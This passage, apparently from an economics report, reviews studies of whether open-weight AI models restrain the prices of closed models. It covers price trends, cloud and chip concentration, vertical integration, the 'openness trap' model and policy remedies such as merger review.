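A good test of whether open models restrain prices would compare closed models that suddenly face a strong open substitute with closed models that don't, but none of the studies here does this. If open models restrain prices, the models facing new competition should become cheaper relative to the others, or their developers should release cheaper replacements. If both groups' prices move together, better chips and more efficient models are probably the cause. The test would need data on the discounts that large customers negotiate as well as list prices.

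The general fall in prices is weak evidence of open-weight models' effect, because it has several causes. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD says that open-source development has put pressure on incumbents' prices. Mozilla makes a stronger claim, reported by Business Standard (2026), that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced the rest of the market to respond in 2024. But the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, also credits better model design, better hardware and competition among closed developers. The quoted passage doesn't include an estimate of how much each contributed.

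Prices have fallen faster for cheap models than for mid-range ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, or fall by about 47% and 36% a year. This is consistent with open models putting the most pressure on the cheap end of the market, but the cost of running small models may also have fallen faster.

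Individual closed models show little sign of price competition. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and their successors often cost the same. If closed developers respond to open models, they mostly do it by offering a better model at the old price or by adding a cheap one to their range. Customers also gain from that, but it is hard to tell whether a release is a response or was already planned. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, and some commentators suspected that American laboratories hold back finished models so they can respond to rival releases, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

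*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study from New York University's Stern School of Business, examines whether customers treat open and closed models as alternatives at all. Lisk used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices did change. Lisk then fitted a nested logit model, a standard model of demand that lets customers switch more readily among open products, or among closed ones, than between the two groups.

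Customers switched between two open products or two closed ones about 15 times more readily than between an open product and a closed one. When one product's price rose by 10%, demand for another product of the same kind rose by about 1.3% on average, while demand for a product of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. By these estimates, a closed developer that raised its price would lose very few customers to open models, which suggests that open models do not tightly limit closed prices.

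The exact ratio depends on an assumption about how much usage takes place outside the products studied. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the observed usage. At 2.5 times, the ratio rises to 52, and at three times Lisk's model breaks down. The data also end before most of the shift that Taboga documents, and week-to-week changes can't capture a switch between AI models that takes a company six months.

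Another of Lisk's results is consistent with competition restraining prices. On average, a product that raised its price by 10% would lose only about 8% of its usage, so its revenue would rise and its serving costs would fall. A seller interested only in immediate profit would therefore have raised its price already. Lisk suggests that developers keep prices low to attract customers who will later find it costly to leave. Developers may also fear that higher prices would eventually drive customers to open models or to another closed developer.

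Investors' reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that they, too, expected open models to compete mainly with one another. Taboga reports that between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open models, fell by 35% and 17%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. A sell-off in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran affected markets on the same days, and the futures may have been thinly traded. Kimi K3 was also not much cheaper to use than the leading closed models, so it gave their customers less reason to leave than an equally good model at DeepSeek's prices would have.

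## Do clouds, chips and public policy strengthen or weaken the effect?

Inference providers can sell an open model's output cheaply only if they can rent chips and data-centre space at a reasonable price. A few large companies supply most of both, and several of them also develop models or invest in firms that do. Vertical integration means common ownership, or a similarly close tie, between successive stages of production. In AI, those stages run from chips and cloud computing to models and the products built on them.

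### From chips to office software

Korinek and Vipra describe vertical integration both upstream and downstream. Upstream, in 2024, Google was making its own AI chips, Amazon and Microsoft were designing theirs, and Nvidia had begun to offer models. Google and Meta trained models on data from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI used posts from X. Downstream, Google and Microsoft had put AI into Gmail and Microsoft Office. OpenAI's customers had created more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT in about a year, which Korinek and Vipra thought might be a first step towards turning the chatbot into a platform.

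A company that controls an input can refuse to sell it to rivals or charge them more, and one that controls a popular product can steer its users to its own model. Economists call this foreclosure. Giving only some customers access to a model can have a similar effect in the markets where those customers compete. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. Integration may also leave fewer independent companies to try new ideas.

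Integration has benefits too. Suppose a developer spends $50 million adapting its software to one cloud company's chips. The cloud company can then raise its charges by almost $50 million before it becomes cheaper for the developer to repeat the work elsewhere. A developer that foresees this "hold-up" may not invest, and common ownership removes the problem. Integration can also eliminate a double markup, where the cloud company adds a profit margin to the price of computing and the developer adds another.

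### Microsoft, Google and the developers they supply

In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also developing competing models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. They thought that being Anthropic's preferred cloud provider gave Google similar power over that start-up.

OpenAI's tie to Microsoft has since loosened. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI formed a partnership with Amazon in February 2026 and that a new agreement with Microsoft in April let it offer its models on other platforms. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) also describes the end of Microsoft's exclusive access. According to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy,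 2026), the revised terms also let Microsoft compete directly with OpenAI, and in June it released seven models of its own.

Microsoft would now lose a lot of revenue if it severely damaged OpenAI's business. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. The 70% figure is an estimate, and the revenue from OpenAI includes Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's earnings as well as payments for cloud services.

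Amazon and Microsoft, like Google, have invested in Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon announced another $5 billion investment, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

A developer that can choose among several clouds is harder for any one provider to shut out of the market. But Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so when one developer cuts prices to win customers from the other, they gain less than an investor in only that developer would. Open models from companies outside these arrangements therefore matter more as a source of price competition.

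### Where the profit goes when weights are free

A developer that releases a model's weights can't control who serves the model, unless the licence restricts hosting. A cloud company can't make such a model exclusive, and an inference provider that has a dispute with one cloud company can run the same weights on another's servers. But every running copy still needs chips and electricity, and whoever controls those can charge for them.

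Suppose the computing for a million tokens costs $1 to supply. At a price of $1, buyers want 8 billion batches of a million tokens, and each $1 increase in price reduces demand by 1 billion batches. If one company owns the only model and another owns the only cloud, the cloud company maximises its profit by charging the developer $5 per batch, and the developer then adds $2. The table compares this with other arrangements, leaving out the cost of training models and building data centres.

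| Arrangement | Price per unit | Developer's profit | Cloud companies' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, one cloud | $7 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| The same two companies, merged | $5 | $16 billion, shared | |
| Closed model, competing clouds | $5 | $16 billion | $0 |
| Open model, one cloud | $5 | $0 | $16 billion |
| Open model, competing clouds | $1 | $0 | $0 |

If the developer and the cloud company merge, the price falls by $2 because they add one markup instead of two. Publishing the weights lowers it by the same amount, because competition among inference providers eliminates the developer's margin. The cloud company then sells twice as much and takes the entire profit. Buyers get the $1 price expected from Bertrand competition among those providers only if computing is competitive too.

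The real market lies somewhere between the last two rows. In its June 2026 brief, the OECD cites estimates that three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. These figures are old, and the first covers all cloud computing, so they give only a rough idea of how much power suppliers have over AI computing prices today.

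The OECD finds the most competition among model developers. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and most held that position for only a few months. It sees greater risks in other parts of the AI market. Chip buyers depend on few suppliers and on the software written for their chips, and cloud companies can bundle AI with services that customers already use. Exclusive deals can keep newcomers from getting valuable data, and default settings can discourage users from switching applications. The OECD notes that high concentration does not by itself prove harm, which also depends on how companies behave.

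According to the OECD, open-source development lowers entry costs and makes buyers less dependent on a few providers, but it can also create ecosystems and exclusive bundles that favour early leaders. For instance, a company might give away a model and earn money from tools that work best on its own cloud. Open weights also don't cover the cost of data centres. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

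Some of this spending could make computing more competitive. Anthropic's orders help Amazon produce its own chips in volume, and those chips give customers an alternative to Nvidia's. If Amazon also rents them to companies that host open models, Anthropic's orders will have helped competitors of its own closed models.

### One supplier with two fees

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what would happen to the rest of the economy if nothing restrained AI prices. In the model, a country imports AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges each firm a fee for access and another for each unit it uses. Firms that adopt AI in one sector stop hiring unskilled workers, who move to the other sector and push down wages there.

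The usage fee raises firms' cost per unit, and therefore their prices. The access fee adds to each firm's fixed costs. If a firm's other fixed costs are $1 million and the access fee is another $1 million, the sector can support only half as many firms at a given level of national income, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. Both fees also send money abroad.

Usually, a higher price for a technology that replaces workers helps those workers, because firms hire some of them back. In this model, adoption is all or nothing, so a moderate increase in fees brings back no jobs. The displaced workers' real wages may fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again when its supplier raises the price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". This result depends on the sector that absorbs them. If that sector employs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled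 workers may gain from higher fees.

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a single AI supplier typically raises its fees until firms are barely willing to adopt. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton mention open models as a possible restraint but leave them out of their formal analysis. A good open model should restrain both fees at once, because a firm that could get equally good results from it for $2 million a year would refuse any combination of fees that came to more. However, assuming a single supplier overstates the power of today's developers. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that limiting profits too severely could weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

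### When compulsory openness raises the price

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues show how a rule that governments might adopt to restrain prices, requiring openness, could backfire. Their economic model has two periods and three companies: an established developer, a "deployer" that builds an application on the developer's AI model, and an entrant whose competing AI model arrives in the second period.

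The established developer first chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model for its users. A better application attracts more use, and the deployer learns from that use how to adapt this model more cheaply. In the second period, the deployer either stays with the established developer or switches to the entrant.

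Openness helps the developer attract use now, but some of the published information and tools also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. In the second period both developers charge the low fee, and the deployer stays if

k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the amount of use in the first period, η is the developer's openness, and k measures how much each unit of use reduces the cost of continuing with the same model.

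When k is low, keeping the deployer would cost the developer too much, so the developer charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the deployer leave. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. At a higher k, the developer chooses Defend, which keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching less attractive. When k is higher still, it chooses Dominate, which charges the low fee to build up use. The experience the deployer gains then lets the developer be more open without losing the deployer.

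Requiring full openness undermines Dominate. The entrant's model becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period. With the parameter values from one of the paper's illustrations and k set at 0.26, the developer chooses an openness of 1.41 out of a possible 1.5 and a fee of 0.5 if there is no rule. With the rule, openness rises by 6% and the fee rises fivefold, to 2.5. The deployer's work on adaptation falls by 42% in the first period and rises by only 4% in the second. Total welfare, which adds users' benefits to the profits of all three companies, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

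In this illustration, the trap covers only a narrow range of k. The developer chooses Dominate when k is between about 0.237 and 0.267, the highest value analyzed, but the rule reduces welfare only when k is above about 0.257. At 0.25, the rule raises welfare by 6%. The parameter values are illustrative, so nobody knows where real applications fall.

The result depends most on the assumption that experience with one model is useless with another. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, which adds a second coefficient for how much that experience lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's model. At the same parameter values, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds about 0.005, which is less than 2% of k in the example. A company that has built good tests for its application, or learned what its users want, can probably carry over more of its experience than that.

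The analysis also leaves out competing hosts, as well as deployers that run a model themselves. If the developer had to publish its weights and tried to charge five times as much for access, the deployer could buy access to the same model from another inference provider. The trap is therefore a weaker argument against open weights with many hosts than against making closed services disclose more. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models are equally capable and that the deployer considers only current profit when deciding how much to invest in adaptation.

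They use the same framework to study a merger between the developer and the deployer. The merger removes the fee between them, which encourages more work on the application, but commits the application to the developer's model. If k is high, the merger sacrifices little because the deployer would have stayed anyway. If k is low, the merged company gives up a competing model that would have been cheaper to adapt. At the parameter values above, the merger raises total welfare once k exceeds about 0.18. Letting the merged company use the entrant's model for some of its work reduces any loss.

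Subsidies for using AI can backfire for a similar reason. In another of the paper's illustrations, the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit it uses. For some values of k, the developer then switches from Dominate to Defend and raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. Even after the subsidy, the deployer pays 2.0, more than twice as much as before, for a less open model. For other values, the developer switches from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the deployer and users, not counting the cost to taxpayers.

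### Which remedies still work?

Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments encourage open-source development, among other measures. The example of the single cloud suggests that this helps buyers most when computing is also competitive. Otherwise, part of the benefit of public support for open models would go to the companies that supply the chips and data centres.

Data sharing looks less promising, since user data is not the main source of improvement in models. Korinek and Vipra discuss public training datasets and, in some cases, compulsory sharing, but acknowledge that sharing can conflict with privacy law. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that open-source components and ordinary contracts already give firms broad access to AI inputs, which weakens the case for compulsory access or data sharing. This argument is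 reasonable for models and perhaps data, but open-source components don't give anyone access to chips.

Common interfaces let a business change models without rewriting its software. They would be cheap to introduce and should make more of a company's experience transferable. In Xu and colleagues' framework, that can remove the openness trap. But OpenRouter's customers already have a common interface, and Lisk found that they still rarely switched between open and closed models. Even with a common interface, a company has to find out whether a new model will handle its work reliably.

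Merger review can address harmful acquisitions, which open weights do largely nothing to prevent. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop such deals in advance, since a buyer can absorb a start-up's trade secrets before a court undoes the purchase. They would extend this scrutiny to investments and exclusive contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI's history supports this extension, because the companies have repeatedly changed their relationship without merging.

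Non-discrimination rules would require companies to offer similar customers similar terms, as American law requires of electricity companies. Korinek and Vipra would apply them to model developers, but hosts of open models might benefit more if the rules covered cloud companies that also sell closed models. One disadvantage is that a strict rule could prevent a closed developer from offering a discount only to customers who are about to leave for an open model. The rules could also come too late. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before such obligations apply, while the OECD finds that leads in AI models last months. The OECD also notes that acting early may hamper innovation.

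Safety concerns could limit open release, the most direct remedy. Korinek and Vipra write that it "would no longer be feasible" if models posed severe safety risks, and that competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety research. In that case, they say, governments might have to give up some of the benefits of competition. If developers stopped publishing weights above a certain level of ability, buyers who needed more capable models could choose only among closed developers. Those buyers would depend on merger review, common interfaces and non-discrimination rules, which don't require published weights.
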